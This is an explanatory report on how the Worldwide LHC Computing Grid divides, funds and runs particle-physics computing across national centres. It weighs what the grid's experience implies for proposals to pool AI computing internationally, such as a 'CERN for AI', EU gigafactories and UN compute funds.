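# The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid as a model for shared international AI computing

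## How the grid divides LHC computing among national centres

The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG, or the grid) is a network of computing centres that stores and analyses data from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. The accelerator collides protons, and four large detectors, named ATLAS, CMS, ALICE and LHCb, record the particles that come out. CERN supplies about a fifth of the processing power used to analyse this data. The rest comes from national laboratories and universities in more than 40 countries, each of which pays for its own machines and promises part of them to the experiments.

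Proposals for a "CERN for AI" have drawn interest in the grid from outside physics. Few countries can afford the computers that the largest AI models need, and the grid looks like a working example of countries pooling theirs. Whether AI computing could be shared in the same way depends partly on whether states are willing to share machines and partly on whether distant sites can divide the work. The work of processing LHC data is easy to divide, more because of the physics of collisions than because of clever engineering.

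### Why CERN did not build one large centre

Robertson (2026) recalls in *Early history of the LHC Computing Grid* that the LHC budget did not include computing at CERN. Even if hardware prices kept falling at their usual rate, CERN's likely funding would not have covered the computing the detectors needed, so most of the capacity had to come from outside the laboratory.

One big centre could probably have done the job if somebody had paid for it. In the late 1990s, physicists and computing staff from Europe, the US and Japan studied the options in a project called MONARC. They wrote a program that simulated computing centres, with jobs competing for processors, databases and network links. They ran sets of the expected LHC work through it, both with everything at CERN and with regional centres around the world. In *Models of Networked Analysis at Regional Centres for LHC Experiments*, Aderholz,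 Amako and colleagues (2000) found both designs feasible with the hardware and networks they expected by 2005.

So they argued for regional centres on other grounds. Physicists could analyse data without moving to Geneva. Short network links would always be cheaper and faster than intercontinental ones, so it made sense to keep copies of the data near the people using them. Resources, especially skilled staff, were hard to gather in one place, so having many centres would provide more computing in total. *US ATLAS and US CMS HPC and Cloud Blueprint* (Barreiro Megino, Bryant and colleagues, 2023) adds that national funding agencies prefer to spend their money on education, science and industry in their own countries.

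Most large experiments before the LHC had centralised their analysis, and Aderholz and colleagues traced earlier failures of distributed analysis mainly to poor support at the remote sites. They proposed a hierarchy with CERN as Tier-0. Each experiment would have about five Tier-1 centres, including CERN's own, each roughly a fifth of CERN's size and offering a full range of services. Smaller Tier-2 centres would do more limited work. A review for CERN adopted a very similar scheme in February 2001. In *Report of the Steering Group of the LHC Computing Review*, Bethke, Calvetti and colleagues (2001) still expected CERN to supply about a third of the capacity.

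### When the grid began

Sources disagree about the grid's age because they count from different events. CERN's Council, where its member states vote, approved the first phase on 20 September 2001. CERN (2001) announced a prototype phase for 2002 to 2004 and construction of the working version from 2005 to 2007. CERN Courier's *The LCG gets started…* (2003) gives 2002 as the launch year because work began then. ("LCG" was the project's name before "Worldwide" was added.) A first trial service opened in September 2003.

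Funding agencies promise computing capacity to the experiments under a memorandum of understanding that dates from 2005. The collaboration seems to count its age from that year, as Lazuka's *Celebrating two decades of global scientific computing* describes the twentieth-anniversary event that CERN held in December 2025. The public inauguration took place on 3 October 2008, three weeks after the first beams. By then the grid had more than 140 centres in 33 countries, according to *World's biggest computing grid launched* (2008). An accident in September had already stopped the accelerator, and the grid did not receive its first large flow of collision data until 2010.

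### From the detector to a physicist's screen

Inside ATLAS or CMS, bunches of protons cross 40 million times a second. A filtering system at the detector, called the trigger, keeps roughly a thousand of these crossings each second and discards the rest. Physicists call each crossing it keeps an "event", or loosely a collision, though about 40 protons collide in a typical crossing.

Collision data goes first to CERN's data centre, the Tier-0, which archives the raw data. The Tier-0 also does a first pass of reconstruction, in which software calculates the particles' momenta and energies from the detector's electronic signals. It then sends the raw data and the results to other centres.

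The Tier-1 centres are large national facilities with round-the-clock support. Together they hold a second permanent copy of the raw data, with each centre keeping a share. They also reprocess old data when physicists improve the code or understand the detector better.

Every stage of processing shrinks the data. The MONARC planners assumed that each collision would produce a megabyte of raw data, reduced to 100 kilobytes after reconstruction and 10 kilobytes in the form used for most analysis. At those sizes, a billion collisions fill a petabyte (a million gigabytes) in raw form but only 10 terabytes in analysis form, which a university can store fairly easily.

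Tier-2 centres, mostly at universities and research institutes, analyse data and simulate collisions. The simulation software generates a collision, sends the resulting particles through a model of the detector, mimics the electronics, and reconstructs the outcome with the same programs that handle real data. Physicists need billions of these simulated collisions to know what their detector would record if a given theory were true. The Tier-2 centres then send the simulated data to a Tier-1 centre for safekeeping.

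A physicist names the dataset she wants and submits her analysis program. The system packages her software environment, finds a centre that already holds the data, splits the task, runs the parts there and returns the results. The grid originally sent jobs to the data because datasets are much larger than programs. *First Experiences with LHC Grid Computing and Distributed Analysis* (Fisk, 2010) reported about 100,000 such analysis submissions a day from CMS alone in the first year, and put the division of processing at roughly 20 per cent for CERN, 40 per cent for the Tier-1s and 40 per cent for the Tier-2s. The WLCG collaboration's current description of the tiers still puts CERN's share at about 20 per cent. Physicists also use departmental clusters, sometimes called Tier-3, which have no formal agreement with the collaboration.

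### Links, software and trust

The LHC Optical Private Network joins CERN to the Tier-1s by fibre. Its links started at about 10 gigabits per second each. By October 2024, the connections into the Tier-0 totalled 2.88 terabits per second, according to Martelli's *LHCOPN update* (2024). A second network, LHCONE, carries most of the traffic between Tier-1s and Tier-2s and keeps it separate from other sciences' traffic.

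Middleware is the software that lets separately owned centres accept each other's users, jobs and data. In the early 2000s, research projects on both sides of the Atlantic were writing their own versions, so the experiments had to deal with many different interfaces. According to Robertson, the partners agreed that every centre would support a base set of functions, such as accepting a job, storing a file or reporting its status. A centre could provide these functions with the same software as other centres, with standard interfaces, or with anything compatible, so it did not have to copy CERN's systems to join.

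Each experiment runs its own system on top of the middleware to distribute work, such as PanDA for ATLAS and GlideinWMS for CMS. These systems send placeholders called pilot jobs to the centres' queues, and each pilot fetches a task only once it starts running on a machine. If one centre's queue is slow, the waiting tasks run elsewhere, and the delayed pilot fetches other work when it starts. A shared read-only file system delivers the experiment's software to the machines, so jobs can use the same programs in Tokyo as in Bologna.

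Centres also need a way to accept jobs from users they don't know, such as a physicist in Prague who wants to run a job in Tokyo. For most of the grid's life, they have used digital certificates. A recognised authority vouches for the physicist's identity, her experiment vouches for her membership, and the Tokyo centre accepts both because the partners have agreed in advance whom to trust. The collaboration is now replacing certificates with tokens, a more modern kind of digital pass. Litmaath (2026), in *WLCG evolution towards the High-Luminosity LHC*, expects users to need no certificates of their own by 2028. Under either system, a centre's local security policy takes precedence over the grid's. States keep control of their machines when they join, which probably made it easier for them to agree.

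### Why the work divides so well

The work divides well among centres because each collision is statistically independent of every other. Barreiro Megino and colleagues note that a single processor core with a few gigabytes of memory can process one in seconds. Software can therefore process collisions in any order, on any machine, and combine the results at the end.

LHC computing is high-throughput computing, in which many independent jobs run side by side and only the total finished over weeks or months matters. In tightly coupled computing, by contrast, processors must constantly exchange results, so one slow link or machine delays all of them. Weather forecasting is tightly coupled because the air over one town depends at each moment on the air over the next. Training a large AI model is usually tightly coupled too.

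Some invented but plausible numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose one experiment records a billion collisions in a year, about what the planners expected, and each takes 20 seconds to process on one core. If the collisions are split into 500,000 jobs of 2,000 each, a job takes 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours. With 100,000 cores, the jobs run in five rounds, and the whole year's data are processed in about 56 hours.

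If a machine fails just before its job finishes, someone has to rerun that job. This loses about 11 of the 5.6 million core-hours and affects no other job. If the same 100,000 cores were working on one tightly coupled calculation, a single machine that stalled for an hour could leave all of them idle, wasting 100,000 core-hours.

The jobs also put little load on the network. At a megabyte per collision, a job's input is two gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit link can carry in under two seconds. The job then runs for 11 hours without needing data from any other job.

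In practice, the grid also tolerates differences in speed between centres. When ATLAS reprocessed its data in the spring of 2010, ten Tier-1 centres each took a share. By Fisk's account, the fastest finished in three days, the second slowest in a week, and the whole exercise took 12 days. One centre took four times as long as another, but this hardly mattered because the faster centres did not have to wait for the slower ones at every step.

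When physicists borrow supercomputers, they have little use for the expensive internal networks, which are built for tightly coupled work. The WLCG collaboration's strategy paper reports "little or no use" of MPI, the standard software for passing messages between processors during a calculation. Physics jobs can also suit these machines poorly. On one American machine, users must book at least a whole node, and a simple ATLAS simulation job spread across a node's 256 logical cores used less than 30 per cent of the processor time. Setting up the job and merging its outputs wasted the rest. To reduce this waste, Barreiro Megino and colleagues describe running several smaller jobs on each node, which in effect makes the supercomputer work more like the grid.

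### How practice has left the original design

The strict hierarchy was designed for scarce network capacity. Planners in the late 1990s had experiments copy data to many places in advance because they could not count on fetching it when needed. The network turned out better than expected, and by September 2010 it was "the most reliable resource for LHC computing", according to *Network Requirements* (2010). CMS was already sending data from any Tier-1 to any Tier-2, and a growing number of transfers ran directly between Tier-2s.

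The WLCG strategy paper calls the tier scheme "partially obsolete". Any site can exchange data with any other, and two centres of the same tier can differ widely in what they offer. Tier-2s can run every kind of ATLAS and CMS job. The labels survive because they are a simple way to set what a country promises and how good the service must be. In Litmaath's account, all permanent copies of the data must still stay with the Tier-0 and Tier-1 centres, even where commercial clouds hold extra copies.

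Counts of the grid's size vary by date and source. *WLCG Status Report* (Campana, 2024) listed 159 sites in May 2024, and *WLCG status and news* (Campana, 2024) listed 164 that October. In 2026, CERN's web page *The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG)* listed more than 170 sites in 42 countries, with about 1.4 million processor cores and 1.5 exabytes of storage (an exabyte is a thousand petabytes). The collaboration's own site, *Worldwide LHC Computing Grid*, put storage at 2 exabytes the same year. Litmaath's talk of June 2026 gave "140+ sites", which is probably a loose lower bound rather than a sign that the grid has shrunk. The grid had 150,000 cores in 2010, so by this crude measure its processing capacity has grown at least ninefold.

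The number of Tier-1 centres has risen more slowly, from eleven at the 2008 inauguration to fifteen in October 2024. The collaboration endorsed a Polish centre in December 2023 and one in Beijing in June 2024. By June 2026, a university in Bucharest had joined them.

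## Who pays for the grid and how well it has worked

Funding agencies pledge set amounts of processing, disk and tape to the LHC experiments for a year at a time. WLCG counted 66 signed agreements with agencies in its 2023 strategy. The pledges seem to rest more on goodwill than on law, but the agencies have mostly kept them, and the experiments have often received much more processing than was pledged.

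### The yearly cycle

The experiments ask for capacity about a year before they need it. In early 2024, each one reported its computing use in 2023, its plans for 2024 and its needs for 2025. The reports went to the Computing Resources Scrutiny Group, a panel of ten people from CERN, Europe and North America. The panel sent written questions, met the experiments' computing representatives, let them correct factual errors in its draft and then made recommendations (Sinervo, 2024, *Computing Resources Scrutiny Group Report*).

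The recommended amounts of computing capacity go to the Computing Resources Review Board, where the funding agencies sit with the managers of CERN and the grid. Between the board's spring and October meetings, the agencies work out what they can offer. The deadline for 2027 pledges was 14 September 2026 (WLCG, 2026). At the October meeting, the board compares the pledges with the recommended amounts. The promised capacity must then be available for 12 months from the following April.

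In 2024 the panel endorsed every request for 2025 in full. The requests totalled 18 per cent more processing, 20 per cent more disk and 27 per cent more tape than it had recommended for 2024. The panel does sometimes recommend less than the experiments ask for. In March 2026 it proposed cuts of around 10 petabytes, mostly disk, to the CMS and ALICE requests, according to the April minutes of WLCG's Management Board. These cuts were small compared with the 387 petabytes of disk that CMS alone had requested for 2025.

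### What a country signs

A new country first discusses its contribution with the experiments it wants to support, then signs a memorandum of understanding. LCG's *Memorandum of Understanding for Collaboration in the Deployment and Exploitation* (2004), a draft from March of that year, gives a good idea of the terms, though the signed text may differ. Under the draft, the agreement would not be legally binding. Each centre would pay its own costs and promise its "best efforts" within the limits of its funding, and an agency could leave with 12 months' notice.

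The draft was stricter about data. A centre that withdrew had to keep its stored data accessible for at least 12 months after it stopped other services. No centre could reduce its pledged storage until it had arranged to move the affected data elsewhere.

If a country failed to deliver, the other members would take up the matter first, and then the review board would. The board could seek more capacity from others or tell the experiments to scale down their plans. It could not fine anyone, but it received a yearly account of how much capacity each centre had pledged and provided, and how much was used, so an agency that fell short would have to explain itself to the others.

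The memorandum also sets service levels for each tier, which *Planning for SC4 and the Initial LHC Service* (Shiers, 2005) reproduced in draft. CERN had to be available to record raw data 99 per cent of the time and start work on any interruption within four hours. Tier-1 centres had to be available 99 per cent of the time to accept data from CERN while the accelerator was running, and 97 or 98 per cent for most other services. Tier-2 centres had to reach 95 per cent, and outside working hours they could take up to 72 hours to respond to a problem. Over a full year, 98 per cent availability allows about a week of downtime and 95 per cent allows 18 days. The collaboration approved a new version of these service levels in May 2024, so the current figures may differ.

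### How much each country should give

As a guideline, the share of an experiment's computing that a country provides should match its share of the experiment's authors. Suppose an experiment has 3,000 authors, 150 of them at institutes in one country, and needs 200 petabytes of disk from the national centres. The country has 5 per cent of the authors, so it should pledge 10 petabytes. If it pledges only six, the experiment has to find the other four elsewhere or manage without them.

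WLCG says its memorandum gives it no right to enforce this guideline, although individual experiments can have stricter agreements with agencies. In the grid's early days, the collaboration compared pledges with author numbers every year. It stopped during the LHC's first run, which ended in 2013, and the 2023 strategy recommends resuming the comparison.

Spain fell short of its commitment but stayed in the collaboration. It signed in 2007 and agreed to supply 5 per cent of the Tier-1 and Tier-2 capacity for ATLAS, CMS and LHCb. Money from its national particle physics programme then fell from about €2.5 million a year to about €0.5 million in 2019. According to CIEMAT's *Grid Computing for LHC*, slides from one of the Spanish centres, the country's contribution dropped to 4 per cent and then to 3 per cent. Spain made up some of the loss with regional and institutional money, European recovery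 funds, and time on a supercomputer in Barcelona.

### What it costs

The collaboration does not seem to publish a total cost for the grid. A total would be hard to compile because each country pays for its own machines, and the costs, including electricity, are spread across dozens of agencies and universities.

CIEMAT puts Spain's direct spending since 2001 at about €26 million, with the host institutions adding a similar amount. The Spanish groups estimate that they need €4.8 million for 2027 to 2029, or €1.6 million a year, to supply a 5 per cent share. The Nordic countries run a single Tier-1 centre spread over Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. NordForsk's *Nordic WLCG Tier-1 facility* gives the centre's 2025 spending as 15.2 million Norwegian kroner (roughly €1.3 million) for staff, operations, software development and networks. The accounts have no line for hardware. GridPP (2014),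 the UK's national LHC computing project, gives the staff of its Tier-1 centre as 19.5 full-time posts, or 17.5 if its funding stayed flat.

Multiplying Spain's estimate by 20 gives about €32 million a year for all the Tier-1 and Tier-2 centres. This figure is crude and almost certainly too low. It is based on the Barcelona supercomputer supplying half the processing, and it leaves out CERN and most of what the host institutions pay. The true total could easily be more than twice as high.

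### Services that nobody funds in common

All the centres need shared services, such as accounting, user support and security coordination, but the grid has no common fund to pay for them. It relies largely on two partners, EGI in Europe and the Open Science Grid (OSG) in the United States, which also serve other sciences and raise their own money. EGI's *CERN Impact Report 2025* (2026) lists software distribution, upgrade coordination and a security incident team among the services EGI provides.

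This saves the grid from negotiating a joint budget, but it also makes it dependent on its partners' plans. EGI's accounting system, which records how much each centre has delivered, reached the end of its life in June 2026, so the grid needed a replacement. The change did not directly affect American centres, because OSG has its own system. Litmaath reports that an EU project will support the new European system, but only until 2029.

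### Reliability and delivery

WLCG says its centres generally exceed the availability targets, and the UK's later record supports this. Its Tier-1 centre was available 92 per cent of the time in 2009, well below the 98 per cent target, but 99.5 per cent in 2013. Two electrical failures reduced its availability by about a percentage point in 2012.

Smaller centres can be less steady. The Helsinki Institute of Physics (HIP, 2026) reports yearly scores for its Tier-2 centre that range from 66 per cent in 2021 to 92 per cent in 2024. The scores are based on CMS's own measure of whether a site is ready for work, so they are not directly comparable with the memorandum's 95 per cent.

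Agencies have also delivered what the experiments needed, at least in processing. Sinervo's figures for 2023 are in thousands of benchmark units, of which a typical processor core supplies nine or ten:

| Experiment | Recommended | Pledged | Used | Used, as share of pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALICE | 1,705 | 1,614 | 1,661 | 103% |
| ATLAS | 3,917 | 3,996 | 6,212 | 155% |
| CMS | 2,870 | 2,949 | 4,686 | 159% |
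| LHCb | 1,363 | 1,297 | 1,402 | 108% |
| Total | 9,855 | 9,856 | 13,961 | 142% |

Pledges matched the recommended total almost exactly, and the experiments used 42 per cent more than that. Most of the extra came from Tier-2 centres, which gave ATLAS and CMS nearly twice what they had pledged. ATLAS used a further 1,667 thousand units from machines outside the grid, which the table does not include.

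The totals don't show shortfalls for individual experiments. LHCb's Tier-1 centres pledged 15 per cent less processing than the panel recommended, and its Tier-2 centres pledged about a third less disk. Across the four experiments, agencies pledged 97 per cent of the recommended disk and 99 per cent of the tape. Only processing has a surplus, probably because a centre can lend idle processors for a night but has to keep data for years.

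The close match is also weak evidence that the experiments get all the computing they could use, because they know that budgets are flat and probably shape their requests to fit. In 2014, GridPP expected the available computing to limit how much data the experiments could record in the LHC's second and third runs.

### The data challenges

The High-Luminosity LHC is an upgrade of the accelerator that will produce far more collisions. Campana, Britton and Boccali give its starting date as 2030 in *The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid input to the ESPP24-26*. To prepare, the collaboration runs data challenges, in which centres send each other large amounts of data on top of their normal traffic to find out what fails.

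Planners estimate that the upgraded LHC will need 4.8 terabits per second of network capacity to send data from CERN to the Tier-1 centres. Including traffic between all the other centres doubles the estimate to 9.6 terabits per second. *Data Challenge 2024 Retrospective* (Christidis, 2024) reports that the 2021 data challenge reached 0.96 terabits per second, a tenth of that total.

The second challenge ran for 12 days in February 2024 and aimed for a quarter of both figures. Arora, Agostini and colleagues (2024) found in *WLCG/DOMA Data Challenge 2024 Final Report* that the grid easily reached 1.2 terabits per second for exports from CERN. It also reached the full target of 2.4 terabits per second, but only for a few hours at a time. The organisers had hoped to sustain that rate for 48 hours, according to WLCG's *DC24 Retrospective* (2024).

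The ALICE experiment beat its targets by 40 per cent. ATLAS did well in the simpler part of the test, but it averaged 1.0 terabits per second against a target of 1.4 in the last five days, when more than 1,200 links were in use.

The network caused few of these problems. Most of ATLAS's drops came from the central software that schedules file transfers. It handled requests in the order they arrived, so urgent exports from CERN waited behind routine transfers between small centres. When ATLAS later repeated the export test alone, the rates generally improved.

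By spring 2026, everyday traffic had reached the peaks of the 2024 challenge. The next challenge should take place in February and March 2027, a few months later than first planned. It was meant to reach half of the High-Luminosity rate, but Litmaath warns that the available hardware may not allow this. The rewritten transfer software is also late, and Bouvet and Duflot (2026) mention in *Nouvelles de WLCG / FR* that an important developer has left.

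### What a flat budget buys

Most agencies spend about the same on LHC computing every year. Hardware has become cheaper, so this money has bought roughly 15 per cent more capacity each year, a rate that doubles capacity in about five years. Agencies have also provided extra in unusual years, such as 2016, when the accelerator performed better than planned.

The 15 per cent depends on falling prices, but prices are rising in 2026. Litmaath describes hardware costs as "badly hit by AI factories". Bouvet and Duflot report that the price of flash memory wafers rose about 250 per cent in a year, and that manufacturers will not add capacity until 2027 or 2028. The University of Helsinki abandoned a computer purchase because of the increases. ALICE-USA (2026), which runs American centres for ALICE, says it had "a nice 2026 plan" until the "budget and AI price disaster". If prices stay this high,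 flat budgets will buy much less growth than they used to.

### Weaknesses the collaboration admits

The 2023 strategy acknowledges that the grid has staffing and funding problems. Fewer people now run it, both at the centres and in the experiments. American and European grants once paid for much of the middleware, but some of that funding has ended, especially in Europe. Institutes now maintain much of the software voluntarily, without a formal agreement. Countries get formal credit for the disks they provide but not for the programmers who maintain the transfer system, so it isn't surprising that the software has become a weak point.

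Change is also slow. The centres are independent, so the collaboration introduces new features gradually to avoid interrupting the service, and some people resist altering a system that works. Replacing digital certificates with tokens has taken years. In January 2026, WLCG (2026) announced work on a technical roadmap for 2026 to 2030, with specific milestones. The *Physics Briefing Book* (de Blas, Dunford et al., 2025), prepared for the update of Europe's particle physics strategy, has a chapter on computing that covers careers and sustainability as well as resource needs.

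Supercomputers are a growing source of friction. Many agencies expect to meet part of their pledges with time on national supercomputers, which they already pay for. The experiments want capacity that works like that of any other grid centre and stays level all year, while supercomputers tend to offer temporary allocations under their own rules. Barcelona's machine supplies about half of Spain's pledged processing, but its network restrictions limit it to generating and simulating collisions. The Spanish centres have stopped buying their own processors, and CIEMAT warns that losing the Barcelona agreement, which is not guaranteed to continue, would leave them badly short of processing capacity.

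Newer supercomputers get much of their power from graphics processors (GPUs), but most LHC software was written for ordinary processors. Physicists have to rewrite it and check that the results have not changed. Smirnova (2026) reported in April that no experiment was ready to request or accept pledges of GPUs, although all plan to use mixed hardware after the upgrade.

### What the upgrade will need

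CIEMAT expects about ten times as much data from the upgraded accelerator's first run. Capacity growing by 15 per cent a year would take more than 16 years to increase tenfold, so the experiments are also trying to shrink their data formats, keep fewer copies and speed up their programs.

Bouvet and Duflot cite an estimate from CMS's March 2026 plans that the experiment would need about 25 million benchmark units of processing at the start of the High-Luminosity run. All four experiments together used 14 million in 2023. CMS asked for 4.2 million for 2025. At 15 per cent growth a year, that would reach only 8.4 million by 2030, about a third of what it needs. The processors it needs, if bought for a single data centre, would fill 170 racks, draw 5 megawatts and cost about 100 million Swiss francs, plus 2 to 5 million a year for electricity. Bouvet and Duflot add that CMS's minimal scenario,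 which assumes the least technical progress, does not fit the expected budget.

The size of the upgrade is also changing where American centres plan to put their machines. A US task force for CMS has suggested concentrating storage at Fermilab, the national laboratory near Chicago, and leaving some university centres with processors only. Fermilab has enough space for all the disks but not enough electrical power for the processors its Tier-1 role will require. The CMS collaboration has not yet decided whether to do this.

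### Who else uses it

Several other physics experiments now share parts of the grid. By 2023, four had become official observers: the neutrino experiments DUNE and JUNO, Belle II in Japan, and the gravitational-wave detector Virgo. They attend management meetings and help develop the services. Litmaath's 2026 list of partners also includes the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope project.

WLCG's partner experiments mostly share software, networks and expertise. WLCG expects their computing needs to be small compared with those of the LHC, and it wants to check the effect on resources before admitting new partners. Belle II and DUNE took part in the 2024 data challenge without disturbing the LHC experiments, but they sent far less data than the LHC experiments did.

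The collaboration is now reconsidering who may use the LHCONE network. Draft rules would admit only collaborations related to particle physics. Some members found this too narrow and suggested "fundamental research" instead. Others pointed out that limiting connections to physics laboratories would exclude supercomputer centres that an experiment had hired.

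## What proposals for shared AI computing take from CERN and the grid

Most proposals for a "CERN for AI" are modelled on CERN itself, a single institution with equipment that none of its members could afford alone. The grid's members, by contrast, keep their computers at their own sites. The grid's good record is therefore weak evidence that those proposals would work.

### One laboratory, a few campuses or many centres

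The most literal copy of CERN would be a single laboratory with its own machines. Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, argue for this in Science|Business. They think CERN succeeded partly because a binding treaty secures its public funding for decades and because it brings people and equipment together in one place. The grid has no such treaty, and its machines are spread across more than 160 sites.

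The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, wants to put the machines on one to five very large campuses, with a separate hub for the researchers. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues set out the plan in *CERN for AI* (2024) and expect it to cost €30–35 billion over three years. Their detailed estimate of €31.5 billion includes €13 billion for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors (two AI chips each), €5 billion for the links between them, €6.5 billion for buildings and cooling, and €4.5 billion for 3,000 staff. They expect governments to want a site in every member state, but think this would waste money because chips must exchange data quickly during training.

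CFG's second report, *Building CERN for AI*, kept the cost estimate but took little from CERN's organisation. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) preferred to model the new body on ARPA, the American defence research agency, which gives programme directors wide freedom to run ambitious projects for a few years. They would set it up as a Joint Undertaking, an existing type of EU partnership, while Hoos and Irgens want a treaty.

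Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) wrote *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* for "bridge powers", countries with strong AI research but too little money to compete alone with the US and China. The Blueprint proposes a "semi-distributed" structure with a few core facilities, fewer than there are member states, and some computing elsewhere. Members could contribute money, machines, data or staff, and those that gave more would get more access and broader licences. The Blueprint cites CERN's proportional contributions as a precedent, but CERN's members pay in cash according to national income, so contributions of machines are closer to the grid's pledges. The Blueprint is still a memo, with no founding members or budget. Hoos is one of its 29 authors, so he may accept something looser than a single laboratory.

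Only a federation of national centres closely resembles the grid. *Federated Coordination for European AI Infrastructure* proposes linking Europe's public supercomputers, national clusters and new "AI Factories" (EU-backed AI computing centres) instead of copying the largest AI developers. The proposal appears on Futurium, a discussion platform that the European Commission hosts, and is not Commission policy.

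EGI, which already provides many of the grid's shared services, is moving in this direction. Its head of strategy, Andreozzi (2026), described plans for an "AI-ready" federation in a March talk. EGI also wants to supply computing and storage to AIoD, a European platform that offers AI tools to researchers.

### Who cites the grid

Proposals for shared AI computing rarely mention the grid explicitly. Abecassis and colleagues never name it, and CFG cites CERN mainly as proof that Europe can carry out ambitious research. The clearest claim comes from a paper by American particle physicists, *Building an AI-native Research Ecosystem for Experimental Particle Physics* (Aarrestad, Abdelhamid and colleagues, 2026), which calls their field "the ideal launchpad for a coordinated national AI infrastructure". It points to decades of experience with distributed computing and to LHC experiments that move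 more than an exabyte a year between dozens of centres. This describes the grid, although the paper's chapter on computing does not name it.

Aarrestad and colleagues propose a national plan in which American laboratories and universities would share a core staff of at least 120 full-time posts for five years, modelled on the programmes that support US work at the LHC. They admit that the batch processing their field does well is not enough. Training the largest models takes huge bursts of computing, and AI agents need servers that respond quickly at any hour. Scattered machines would be better suited to training many medium-sized models. So far the plan is a statement of what the physicists want, and they wrote it partly in case new money becomes available.

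In *Networks For AI*, a talk about sending scientific data to AI computers at other sites, the American network engineer Dart (2025) drew a narrower lesson from the LHC, that the grid's networks proved reliable and its storage expensive. This lesson helps with moving data, but it does not settle who should pay for the computers.

### What the EU and the UN have done

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. The result seems to be RAISE (the Resource for AI Science in Europe), which the Commission launched as a pilot in November 2025 and which supports the use of AI in science. The Commission is also backing "gigafactories", much larger computing centres for AI. Xinhua (November 2026), in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*, reported von der Leyen's plan for seven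 of them at about €30 billion. This is close to the sum CFG asked for, but it would pay for more sites than CFG thinks sensible.

Hoos and Irgens say that none of the Commission's initiatives is a CERN for AI. They do not mention RAISE by name, but they dismiss the AI-for-science programme to which it belongs as "largely a bundle of Horizon Europe calls", meaning ordinary EU research grants. They are right that the programme lacks CERN's treaty and single site, but the grid also lacked both, and research grants paid for much of the grid's early software. Unlike the grid, RAISE seems to have no yearly promise from each country to provide a set amount of computing.

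The UN's proposals mostly concern countries with few AI chips of their own. In September 2024 a UN advisory body recommended a global AI fund, which would include a shared pool of computing for developers in low-income countries. Secretary-General António Guterres published financing options in July 2025. According to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*, the aim is a "minimum irreducible AI capacity" for every country. In a later speech published by the United Nations, Guterres mentioned computing credits and shared regional centres, and promised to consult governments about the fund. He told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the target was $3 billion, according to UN Geneva (2026). The fund does not seem to have opened yet.

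*Building a Global Alliance for Compute Power*, from the Brazilian institute ITS Rio, proposes an "Alliance for Compute Power" modelled on GAVI, the alliance that funds vaccines for poorer countries. Donors would pledge money for several years at a time, and recipients would pay a growing share as their economies grew. The alliance might also sell bonds backed by the pledges to raise money sooner. GAVI is probably a better model here than the grid. The grid's members mostly supply computing for experiments in which their own scientists take part, whereas the alliance would help countries with little computing to offer.

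Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) suggests "compute coalitions", in which interested countries pool machines and expertise to depend less on the US and China. One of its examples is Brazil's national AI plan, which supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. None of the examples seems to involve yearly pledges like the grid's.

### The argument from the grid

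Nobody seems to have written out the argument from the grid in full. It would run roughly as follows:

1. States will pledge machines that they own and control.
2. A common purpose will settle who gets the capacity.
3. Members can share the results openly.
4. Slow, steady budgets will buy enough computing.
5. Distant sites can divide the work.
6. So countries can pool computing for AI as they do for the LHC.

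Dividing the work is a technical matter, while the premises about ownership, purpose, openness and budgets are institutional. All of them have held up fairly well in particle physics.

### Will states pledge their machines?

Agencies have mostly kept their pledges to the grid. Andreeva (2025) explains in *WLCG, status and plans* that a distributed grid suits them because it encourages investment in national data centres, networks and expertise.

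CFG blames Europe's weak position in AI on a similar habit of spreading money around. Juijn and colleagues counted about 32,000 AI chips in Europe's eight public supercomputers in 2024, when Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of the year. The EU was paying for more chips, but it spread the money so widely that the share for any one supercomputer could buy no more than about 5,000 of Nvidia's newest processors.

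Even a full pledge would leave the bridge powers far behind the US. In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the US had the equivalent of 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, against 1,079,000 in the US, according to figures Abecassis and colleagues cite from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large computing clusters. The Blueprint responds that five gigafactories with at least 100,000 chips each would arrive by 2027.

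Centres may also refuse to lend what they have. *Federated Compute for Europe (EuroAI)*, another post on the Commission's Futurium platform, argues that computing centres keep unused capacity for themselves and that any scheme based on goodwill will fail. The grid partly contradicts this, since its smaller centres have lent far more processing than they pledged. But many of those centres belong to institutes whose own physicists work on the experiments, whereas AI chips have paying customers. Juijn and colleagues rely on this demand, because they expect to recover much of the investment by renting out the chips if the project fails.

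The EuroAI post suggests a small shared interface through which centres could offer computing capacity whenever they had some to spare. The interface would serve much the same purpose as the grid's middleware. It would make lending capacity easier, but a centre might still prefer to sell it.

A state also cannot pledge chips it cannot buy. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that getting enough computing power in practice means using American chips. The grid relies heavily on American-designed processors too, but no government has much reason to cut off particle physicists. A project set up to challenge American AI companies might be more vulnerable to being cut off. Abecassis and colleagues would avoid foreign-owned machines as far as possible and say that ending the dependence on American chips would take investment in domestic chipmaking. That would probably take many years, and they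 also say that the opportunity to catch up is closing.

### Who would get the capacity?

LHC experiments can justify their computing requests by the number of collisions they expect to record and simulate. A small panel can check the arithmetic, and every country involved wants the same data processed.

AI has no equivalent of the collision count. One government may want a model that works well in its own language, while another may care more about defence. Sixteen EU countries have a joint project, ALT-EDIC, to train models in their own languages. Juijn and colleagues put its budget at under €100 million, which they consider far too little to divide among them. Even the grid has trouble when its users have different purposes, as the dispute over who may use the LHCONE network shows.

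Supporters of the Blueprint would have countries train a model together but each run it separately. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post that presents the plan, compares training a model to writing a book and using it to printing copies. This is a good approach because one general model can serve as the basis for many national versions, but the members would still have to agree on the model's data, languages and safety rules. The Blueprint promises them both stronger militaries and ethical leadership, and some countries may want only one of these.

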